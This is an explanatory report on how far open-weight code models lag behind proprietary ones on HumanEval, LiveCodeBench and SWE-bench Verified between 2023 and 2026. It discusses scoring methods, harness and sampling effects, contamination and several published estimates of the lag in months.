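# How Far Open-Weight Code Models Trail Proprietary Ones on Coding Benchmarks

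## The benchmarks and how a lag is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its weights, the trained numbers that determine its output, are public. A proprietary (or closed) model is available only through its developer's product or programming interface. Some models that write computer code are built specifically for it, but most are general language models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the best-known proprietary models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu in China, Meta in the United States and Mistral in France. Some companies make both kinds. Google publishes the weights of its small Gemma models, while Alibaba offered Qwen2.5-Max only through an interface. Open weights don't imply public training data or a free licence, and some licences rule out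 commercial use.

The lag between open-weight and proprietary models matters mainly because nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the built-in safeguards with some further training. The developer of a proprietary model can block requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. The lag is therefore roughly how long a new capability stays under a developer's control. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this lag for hacking skills and, according to The Decoder, sees it as a chance for defenders with access to the strongest closed systems to prepare. Epoch AI researchers made a similar point about policymakers to Time in 2024.

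### The three tests

Coding is convenient for measuring the gap between open-weight and proprietary models because a computer can run the answers and check them. Published comparisons repeatedly use three benchmarks, or standard sets of automatically graded tasks, which require very different amounts of work.

The oldest of the benchmarks is HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) along with Codex, an early OpenAI code model. It has 164 short Python problems. The model gets the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and has to write the rest. Unit tests, on average 7.7 per problem, then call the function and compare its output with the right answer. One task, `incr_list`, asks for a function that adds 1 to every element of a list, which takes one line of code. A harder task supplies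 a function that scrambles a string by rotating its characters in groups of three, and asks for the function that unscrambles it. Codex solved that one about once in 200 attempts. Chen and colleagues wrote all the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on code from GitHub, a code-sharing site that already contained solutions to existing problem sets. That protection weakened once HumanEval itself was online.

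*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses dates to reduce the chance that a model is tested on problems from its training data. It collects problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and tags each with the day of its contest. A fair score for a model then uses only problems that appeared after its training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data, or after its release date if the developer doesn't publish the cutoff. By May 2024 the benchmark held 511 problems, the oldest from May 2023. Only nine came from Codeforces. An easy problem, in the style of AtCoder's beginner rounds, might give an enemy's stamina A and the damage B of a single blow, and ask how many blows it takes to bring the stamina to zero or below. With A = 7 and B = 3 the answer is 3. The obvious program divides A by B and rounds up, but it can fail when A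 is close to a billion billion, because ordinary decimal division loses the last digits of so large a number. Each problem has about 17 hidden tests on average to catch such errors. The benchmark also has tasks in repairing programs and predicting their output, but "LiveCodeBench score" normally means the score for writing programs.

SWE-bench Verified is much closer to a programmer's job. It is a subset of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which consists of 2,294 real tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task pairs an issue, meaning a user's report of a bug or a missing feature, with the change that the project's maintainers accepted. Many of these tasks turned out to be vague or unfairly graded. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It discarded every task in which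 even one reviewer saw a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of those reviewed. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, published in August 2024, come from the remainder.

For each task, the model receives the issue text and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, and it must produce a patch, a set of edits to the files. The patch counts only if it passes two sets of tests, both hidden from the model: tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and tests that already passed and must still pass, which guard against a fix that breaks something else. In one task from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, a user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1) because the code reads a variable before giving it a value. The test makes the same call and checks that it returns the correct expression.

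*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 39% of the tasks are fixes that would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, and another 52% are fixes that would take under an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. The test is realistic, but it covers a narrow range of software work, namely small repairs in well-known Python projects.

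### Pass@1 and the harness

The usual score on all three is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves on a single attempt. It is the simplest case of a measure that Chen and colleagues call pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, they generate n attempts at each problem (200 in their paper), count the number c that pass the tests, and average this quantity over all problems:

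$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all fail. With k = 1, the whole expression reduces to c/n. Scores for different k are different quantities and can be far apart. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. On SWE-bench Verified, the distinction between one attempt and several can be unclear because some systems write several patches and submit the one that looks best, as Brand and Denain point out.

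Those systems differ in their harness (often called a scaffold), the software around the model that sets the prompt, the tools, the number of steps and the retries during a test. HumanEval barely needs a harness, since the model reads a few lines and writes a few more. Some evidence suggests that such details matter little on simple tests. In a newsletter article on the difficulties of benchmarking, Epoch AI varied the prompts and sampling settings for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 198 questions.

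On SWE-bench Verified, a model needs tools to navigate a large codebase, run code, read error messages and edit the right files. The setup in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the model a command line and two editing tools, tells it how many tokens (pieces of text) it may still use, blocks internet access, and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix. Scores depend on these arrangements. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot, by up to 15. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored 33% with the tools that Brand and Denain used and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own report, which used a harness called Agentless. R1's measured lag behind its proprietary rivals therefore depends heavily on the choice of score.

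One remedy is to run every model in the same plain harness. The SWE-bench team does this with mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line and a simple loop. This makes the comparison fair, though it may understate the ability of a model trained to use particular tools. Standard harnesses also change. Epoch AI rebuilt its own in February 2026 and scores rose significantly, so it re-ran key models. Comparing a proprietary model's score from an old harness with an open-weight model's score from a newer one can make the lag look shorter than it is, because some of the difference may come from the harness.

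Hosting can cause an error in the other direction. Outside testers often run open-weight models through third-party hosting companies. Epoch AI got different scores for the same model from different hosts, partly because some hosts returned errors or cut answers short. These problems were worst with newly released models.

### The lag as a clock

The lag is easiest to picture as a clock. It starts when a proprietary model first reaches a given score on a benchmark and stops when an open-weight model first reaches the same score. Each score has its own clock. Take three invented releases:

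| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January | Proprietary A | 60% |
| May | Proprietary B | 75% |
| September | Open-weight X | 62% |

When X comes out in September, the gap between B and X is 13 points. A proprietary model first reached 60% in January and X is the first open-weight model to do so, so the lag at that score is eight months. A proprietary model first reached 75% four months ago, but no open-weight model has reached it yet, so the lag at that score is at least four months and its final length is unknown.

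Suppose the three scores had instead been 94%, 96% and 94.5%, with the same dates. The gap would be only 1.5 points, but the lag at 94% would still be eight months. The gap in points depends on how fast the best models have been improving and how much room the test has left at the top. It is probably the more useful figure for someone choosing a model today, provided the test resembles their work. How long a capability stays behind a developer's controls has to be measured in months. Epoch AI reported both figures for its composite index, a single score computed from many benchmarks. It estimated an average lag of three months and equated this to around 7 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Methods for combining many such lags into one estimate differ, and the choice of method affects the result.

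The clock's obvious weakness is that it depends on a single model crossing the threshold. If X had scored 59.8%, one task short of 60% on a 500-task test, the clock for 60% would have kept running until the next good open-weight release, perhaps for months.

### Sampling error

How much of a score is luck? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could equally well have used. What one wants to know is the model's success rate on the whole pool. If the model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and that underlying rate, is

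$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 90% on HumanEval has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 164), or about 2.3 points. For 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 85% to 95% for the HumanEval score and from roughly 76% to 84% for the SWE-bench Verified score. Scoring a model only on LiveCodeBench's newer problems increases the standard error because there are fewer of them. Of the 511 problems it held in May 2024, 349 date from September 2023 or later. A model that scores 50% has a standard error of 2.7 points on those 349, compared with 2.2 on the full set.

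If the errors in two models' scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one score, or 2.5 points for two models near 80% on SWE-bench Verified. A lead there has to be about 5 points to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. On HumanEval, with both models near 90%, it has to be about 6.5 points.

This is too strict when both models have done the same tasks, because they tend to find the same ones hard, and comparing them task by task cancels much of the luck. Miller recommends this method and gives the example of two fictional models that score 83.6% and 86.7% on HumanEval. The task-by-task standard error of the 3.1-point difference is 2.1 points, still too large to conclude that the second model is better. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, ran such comparisons across many models and tests and found that, as a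 rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is about as large as that of a single score when each model attempts each task once. For two models near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, this reduces the difference needed to conclude that one is better from 5 points to about 3.5.

A one-point lead therefore doesn't establish that one model is better. It is a difference of five tasks on SWE-bench Verified and fewer than two on HumanEval. If two models near 80% on SWE-bench Verified were equally good, chance would still put one of them at least a point ahead more than half the time. Testers can detect smaller differences by comparing models task by task and averaging over many attempts. In Wang's example of two typical models near 50% on HumanEval, this lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. But it requires results for every task, which a headline score in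 a release announcement doesn't include.

An error of 1.8 points in the open-weight model's score also changes the measured lag by about a month if the best proprietary score is climbing by two points a month, or by three or four months if the climb has slowed to half a point a month.

### Contamination, benchmark-directed training and saturation

The formula covers only luck. It would give the same reassuring 1.8 points for a model that had memorised every answer.

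Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's problems or solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not remember every answer, but they will do better than students who never saw them. Contamination can happen by accident because developers train on large amounts of public text and code.

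In benchmark-directed training, the developer trains the model on tasks made to resemble those of the benchmark. This doesn't require leaked answers. The model does get better at that kind of task, but it is unclear how much of the improvement carries over to other work.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. The remaining differences between their scores are smaller than the sampling error, and there are few higher scores left from which to measure a new lag.

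## Published scores from 2023 to 2026

Companies usually publish a new model's benchmark scores on the day they release it, alongside scores for rival models. They either measure the rivals' scores themselves or copy them from elsewhere, and in 2023 whether an open-weight model appeared to have caught up with GPT-4 depended on which they did.

### GPT-4 and its first challengers

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a HumanEval score of 67.0%, up from 48.1% for GPT-3.5. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), this was the score of the base model, before the further training that turned it into the chat assistant customers used.

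In August 2023, Meta released Code Llama, a family of code models built from its general-purpose Llama 2. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reported 48.8% for the version with 34 billion parameters (another word for weights) and 53.7% for a version with extra training in Python. A third version, which Meta didn't release, reached 62.2%.

Outside developers closed the rest of the gap within days, because anyone could download Code Llama and train it further. Phind, a start-up that makes a programming assistant, scored 67.6% and 69.5% with its two versions. The extra training used about 80,000 programming tasks and took three hours on 32 graphics processors, according to The Decoder's *Fine-tuned Meta Code Llama outperforms GPT-4 in key benchmark*. On 26 August the WizardLM team released WizardCoder-34B, which was also built on Code Llama and scored 73.2%.

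| Open-weight model | Released | HumanEval | GPT-4 score used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B, Python version | Aug 2023 | 53.7% | 67.0% (OpenAI, March) |
| Phind 34B, Python version | Aug 2023 | 69.5% | 67% (OpenAI, March) |
| WizardCoder-34B | Aug 2023 | 73.2% | 67.0% (OpenAI, March) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | Nov 2023 | 79.3% | 84.1% (DeepSeek's own run) |
| Code Llama 70B, Instruct version | Jan 2024 | 67.8% | 67.0% (OpenAI, March) |

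Every model that passed GPT-4 in this table did so against OpenAI's March score. DeepSeek compared its model with its own run of GPT-4, and the model came out about five points behind. The March score was badly out of date by August. At the end of that month, the WizardLM team tested GPT-4 through OpenAI's API and got 82%, as The Decoder reported. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which introduced EvalPlus, a widely used kit for running HumanEval, reports 88.4% for GPT-4. The model card for *WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists the same 88.4% and dates that GPT-4 to May 2023. So when WizardCoder-34B passed the March score, it was probably 9 to 15 points behind the GPT-4 that customers could use.

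Its own score of 73.2% was also favourable because it came from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. With random sampling, the EvalPlus researchers measured a pass@1 of 61.6%. Phind's model barely changed, scoring 71.3% with greedy decoding and 71.6% with sampling.

Open-weight models caught up with GPT-4's March score in a little over five months, but by the end of 2023 they had still not reached its 88.4% score.

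### DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and its three lags

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on 17 June 2024. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares the model with proprietary ones on HumanEval, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. The paper uses the same scripts for every model on HumanEval, and 226 problems from December 2023 to June 2024 on LiveCodeBench. Those problems are all newer than DeepSeek-Coder-V2's main training data, which ended before November 2023.

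| Model | Version or release date | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, first version | 6 Nov 2023 | 87.8% | 37.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 84.2% | 34.6% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April version | 9 Apr 2024 | 88.2% | 45.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 91.0% | 43.4% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 17 Jun 2024 | 90.2% | 43.4% | 12.7% |

The SWE-bench scores in the last column are almost certainly from Lite, although Zhu and colleagues don't name the subset. The SWE-bench website lists Lite as a subset of 300 tasks. Each task is therefore worth a third of a point, and every score must end in .0, .3 or .7 after rounding. All seven non-zero SWE-bench scores in the paper do. If the researchers had used the full set of 2,294 tasks, the chance of that pattern would be less than one in 4,000. The scores can't be from SWE-bench Verified, which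 OpenAI published two months later, and they aren't comparable with later scores on Verified.

The table gives three different lags for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, depending on the benchmark. GPT-4o, the first proprietary model listed to match its 90.2% on HumanEval, came out 35 days before it. On LiveCodeBench, the lag was 69 days, because the April version of GPT-4 Turbo had passed its score of 43.4%. On SWE-bench, the first GPT-4 Turbo scored well above its 12.7%, so the lag was at least 224 days. It would be longer if an earlier model that DeepSeek didn't test had also reached 12.7%.

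The lag was longest on SWE-bench, the test most like a programmer's job. GPT-4o led DeepSeek-Coder-V2 there by 14 points, which is more than four times the standard error of the difference, so sampling error can't explain the result. Proprietary models also varied in skill, and one of them, Claude 3 Opus, scored a point lower than DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on the same tasks.

The 35-day lag on HumanEval is much less reliable. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 148 of the 164 problems (90.2%). If it had solved four fewer, it would have tied with the first GPT-4 Turbo, and the lag would have been 224 days on this test too.

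Later that year, Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) retested DeepSeek-Coder-V2 for comparison with Alibaba's new code models. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* gives it 85.4% on HumanEval, or 140 problems, which is more than four fewer than in DeepSeek's run. The cause of the difference is unclear, but the two runs may have used different prompts or different software to extract the code from the model's answer. Alibaba's set-up did not lower every model's score. Codestral, an open-weight model from Mistral, rose from 78.1% in DeepSeek's run to 81.1% in Alibaba's, and DeepSeek's smaller V2-Lite got 81.1% in both.

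Hui and colleagues used EvalPlus, the kit that had given GPT-4 88.4%. If both scores are taken from EvalPlus, GPT-4 was already above DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in May 2023, and the HumanEval lag is about 13 months instead of 35 days. Neither lag is obviously the right one, because the EvalPlus comparison uses the same kit for both models, while in DeepSeek's comparison one team ran all the models at about the same time.

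### Qwen2.5-Coder and the reasoning models

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in November 2024. It has 32 billion parameters, compared with 236 billion for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and Hui and colleagues describe it as matching GPT-4o's coding ability. Their HumanEval results support this:

| Model | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench, July–September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 85.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 92.7% | 31.4% |
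| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 92.1% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o (August) | 92.1% | 34.6% |
| o1-preview | 95.1% | 43.1% |
| o1-mini | 97.6% | 60.0% |

Qwen's 0.6-point lead on HumanEval amounts to one problem. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about three points behind GPT-4o.

The last two rows show o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first reasoning models, trained to work through a long written chain of steps before answering. o1-mini solved nearly twice as many contest problems as Qwen2.5-Coder. Its lead on HumanEval was only five points, because Qwen2.5-Coder already scored 92.7%, which left just 12 problems unsolved. Someone who looked only at HumanEval in November 2024 would have concluded that open-weight models had caught up, even though OpenAI had opened a large new gap two months earlier.

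DeepSeek closed that gap on 20 January 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a LiveCodeBench score of 65.9% for R1, against 63.4% for the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 and 53.8% for o1-mini. R1 came out a little over four months after o1-mini and 34 days after that version of o1.

LiveCodeBench scores from different reports shouldn't be combined in one ranking, because the reports use problems from different months. In December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model without R1's long reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts it ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 40.5% to 36.3%, on problems from August to November 2024. But the R1 report, published a month later, puts the same version of Claude ahead, by 38.9% to 36.2%. The most likely reason is that the two reports used different selections of problems.

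### Catching up with Claude on SWE-bench Verified

Repairing real software was still the harder test for open-weight models in 2024. In DeepSeek's December comparison on SWE-bench Verified, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 24.5%, the highest of the earlier open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 42.0%, between GPT-4o's 38.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 50.8%. R1 reached 49.2% a few weeks later, just above o1's 48.9%.

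DeepSeek used the Agentless harness, in which the model finds the faulty code, writes a patch and checks it in a fixed order. In that harness, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first listed proprietary model to pass V3's score of 42.0%, so V3 lagged by 65 days at that score. R1 lagged by 90 days at its score of 49.2%. But V3 was the first of these open-weight models to reach GPT-4o's 38.8%, and that took seven and a half months. R1 did not reach Claude's 50.8%.

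DeepSeek's models scored lower in other harnesses. In OpenHands, the model selects which file to open or which command to run next. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) lists V3 at 32.4% and R1 at 34.0% in OpenHands, about 10 and 15 points below their launch scores. R1's lead over V3 shrinks from seven points to less than two. Perhaps R1's training in long reasoning helped it write a patch when the harness had already found the right place in the code, but did little to help it through a long series of small actions.

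*CodeMonkeys* (2025) directly compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a third harness, which generates and tests many candidate patches. Claude's best score was 45.7%, six points above V3's. The researchers used only 100 tasks, too few to establish a six-point difference, but DeepSeek also found Claude ahead in its own tests. The researchers also found that V3 was more than ten times cheaper to run.

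By the end of 2025, scores were in the seventies. The table below shows developers' reported scores for some of the main models, as collected in trackers by There's An AI For That (SWE-bench Verified) and Steel (SWE-bench Verified). The last column shows scores from Vals AI, a company that tests models independently. For its SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Vals AI runs nearly all of them in the plain mini-SWE-agent harness.

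| Model | Released | Weights | Reported | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | closed | 74.9% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | closed | 77.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | closed | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | closed | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | closed | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Dec 2025 | open | 73.1% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | closed | 80.0% | 75.8% |
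| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | open | 76.8% | 70.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Feb 2026 | open | 80.2% | 74.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Feb 2026 | closed | 79.6% | 77.4% |

DeepSeek V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 with a score of 73.1%, 118 days after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reached 74.5% on 5 August. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May, fell two tasks short of 73.1%. If it had solved two more, DeepSeek's lag would have been over six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January 2026 with 76.8%, 120 days after Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed that score.

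These lags barely change with Vals AI's scores, even though those scores are five to seven points lower. V3.2 scored 67.6%, 116 days after GPT-5 exceeded that score. Kimi K2.5 tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 70.0%, again with a lag of 120 days. A common harness lowered the scores of both groups by similar amounts. The seven proprietary models in the table lost an average of 4.4 points. The three open-weight models and the later Kimi K2.6, which fell from 80.2% to 76.2%, lost an average of 5.6. With so few models, that difference is weak evidence that open-weight developers choose more flattering test conditions.

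The reported scores don't all cover the same tasks. Developers sometimes drop tasks that fail to run on their systems. Epoch AI notes on its SWE-bench Verified page that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score would have been about 71.5%, below DeepSeek V3.2's.

When two models are closely matched, the choice of harness can change which one scores higher. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists results from February 2026 for several models in three harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 1.2 points higher than the open-weight MiniMax M2.1 in SWE-agent and 3.6 points higher in OpenHands, but 2.0 points lower in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.5 leads in all three.

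### 2026: from near parity to saturation

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released M2.5 in February 2026 and reported a score of 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified. That was level with GPT-5.2's launch score and within a point of the best proprietary launch score at the time.

M2.5 compares less well in Vals AI's results, where its 74.2% is slightly below the 74.8% of its predecessor, M2.1, and about two points below Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they still make M2.5's launch score poor evidence that it had caught up with the best proprietary models.

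Proprietary and open-weight scores then both rose steeply. In Vals AI's harness, OpenAI's score went from 82.6% with GPT-5.5 to 96.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot's from 78.2% with Kimi K2.7 Code to 93.4% with Kimi K3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, so Moonshot's best score was 1.6 points behind Anthropic's and 2.8 behind OpenAI's.

Two newer models scored even higher when Vals AI last updated the leaderboard, on 1 September 2026. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, three tasks out of 500 ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro (version 0813), which had 96.4%. DeepSeek's model solved all 42 of the tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, while Claude Opus 5 solved 90% of them. DeepSeek's model also cost about $0.10 per task, compared with $1.29 for Claude Opus 5.

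The plain mini-SWE-agent harness doesn't seem to have lowered the proprietary models' scores much. Vals AI also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where it scored 76.4%, six points lower than in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

Vals AI has since archived SWE-bench Verified as saturated and no longer runs new models on it. Claude Opus 5 had left 15 of the benchmark's tasks unsolved. HumanEval was similarly saturated in late 2024, when Qwen2.5-Coder's near-perfect score was little guide to how far it trailed o1-mini on harder problems.

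## Estimates of the lag in months

A lag estimated from a launch score covers one model on one test, and solving a few more or fewer problems can change it by months. Several researchers have therefore averaged the lag over many models or many tests. Their estimates range from a month or two to ten months, and most cover general capability, not just coding.

### Epoch AI's averages

In November 2024, Time reported that Epoch AI estimated the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best proprietary ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

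In October 2025, a year after its earlier estimate, Epoch AI published a much shorter one based on its composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It averaged the lag over all the scores that both open-weight and proprietary models had reached. The average for January 2023 to October 2025 was 3.5 months, though the 90% confidence interval was wide, running from 1.1 months to 5.3. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if the remaining difference isn't statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 points against GPT-4's 126, so it counts as having caught up after about 14 months.

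Llama 3.1 405B looks much better on this index. Epoch AI rated it on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best proprietary model at the time, which was released only 33 days earlier. This is consistent with the 16-month lag, because a model that is far better than earlier open-weight models can be the first to match several proprietary models at once, including older ones. Llama matched GPT-4 after 16 months and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after about one month, so an average lag depends on which score levels it includes.

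In May 2026, Epoch AI published a new average of four months, using a different procedure. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best proprietary model was not significantly better. This rule favors open-weight models, because one counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples when Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher actual score raises the average lag to six months.

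The choice of rule matters for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the index (uncertainty range 148 to 159), while Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5 (151 to 161). Kimi was still behind a five-month-old model under the strict rule, but could count as level with it under the generous one.

Epoch AI describes the gap as slightly larger than in its October estimate. But four months is well within that estimate's confidence interval, and the procedures differ, so this is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

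### Lag at release and lag today

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates each model's lag on the day its weights became public, using scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index measures general capability. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026.

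The best open-weight model overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had replaced it. The lag at release shows how quickly Moonshot caught up, while the lag today shows how old the best open-weight performance is for someone choosing a model now. A day-by-day average like Epoch AI's 2026 figure includes the time between releases, so it is longer than an average of lags at release, even with the same models and scores.

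Both of these lags are backward-looking measures of how long ago proprietary models reached the level of the best open-weight model. A forward-looking lag measures how long open-weight models will take to match today's best proprietary model. The forward-looking lag is more useful for judging how much time is left to prepare for a new capability, but it can only be measured once open-weight models have caught up.

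The lag measured forward from a proprietary model's release can differ a lot from the lag measured back from an open-weight model's release. Raschka's figures imply that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored between Ergo's 323 and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. Unless another open-weight model passed it sooner, Fable 5 stayed ahead of all of them for 148 days, or nearly five months, until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Measured back from Kimi's release, the lag was about two months.

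Until an open-weight model catches up, any estimate of the forward-looking lag is a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) extends the trend lines of Moonshot and Zhipu to the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model from April 2026. It predicts that each company would take a little under nine months from that date to reach the score, with a range of roughly 6.6 to 12.5 months. The backward-looking lag of Kimi K3 on the same index was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

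Extrapolating trends in the lag can be very misleading. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the line reached zero on that date. Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, which sells services for running AI models, didn't take the prediction seriously. He repeated the calculation for 18 Artificial Analysis measures, and the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. On the predicted date, Raschka found the best open-weight model three months behind on another Artificial Analysis index.

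### Public and private benchmarks

A 2026 analysis compares the lag on nine public benchmarks with the lag on eight private ones, whose problems are wholly or mostly off the public internet. Open-weight models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. In both groups the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

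The analysts set a series of threshold scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the lag at each one. They counted each pair of models once per benchmark, even if the pair accounted for several thresholds, which gave about 110 lags. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and R1 crossed some of the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

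The analysts date that lag to January, when the open-weight model came out, rather than to September. Dating lags to the proprietary model's release would make recent gaps look too short. If a proprietary model is three months old, the data can include only lags of less than three months for it, because longer ones haven't ended yet. Dating each lag to its end avoids this problem and makes the current figure comparable with earlier ones.

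The method also gives longer lags than Raschka's because it counts every threshold that an open-weight release is the first to cross, including old ones. Kimi K2.5 contributed one lag of about ten months, even though the model itself was less far behind, because no open-weight model had crossed that threshold before.

Several weaknesses of the data affect the results:

- Many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 come from the developers themselves, so the early part of the trend is less reliable.
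- The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run. Most benchmarks test more proprietary models than open-weight ones, which gives the proprietary side more chances of an early lucky crossing and can lengthen the measured lag.
- Not every benchmark tested every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first decision on which thresholds to keep, and the analysts overruled it in some cases, always to include more.
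- Faulty hosting can lengthen the lag, especially on private benchmarks, where testers often use outside hosts to keep the questions private.

The lags on public and private benchmarks differ by about four months, partly because the benchmarks also cover different subjects. For example, all three tests that the analysts classed as reasoning are private. Proprietary developers may also have had an advantage on some private tests, since OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Still, a lag nearly twice as long on private tests is hard to dismiss, and it fits the suspicion that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models.

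The study has little data on coding in particular. Only four of its 17 benchmarks mainly test software work, and none of them is HumanEval, LiveCodeBench or SWE-bench Verified.

### Estimates for software work

Coding has the shortest recent lag in any of these estimates. Dborin found that the lag on Artificial Analysis's coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two by June 2026. The lag had grown moderately on most of his other measures, so coding accounts for much of the apparent catch-up.

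Private tests of software work give longer lags. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

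In June 2025, METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the best models of late 2024. The horizons and release dates it published give these lags:

| Open-weight model | Released | Horizon | First proprietary model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | 18.5 min | o1-preview (22.1 min) | 105 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 26.9 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version (29.0 min) | 90 days |
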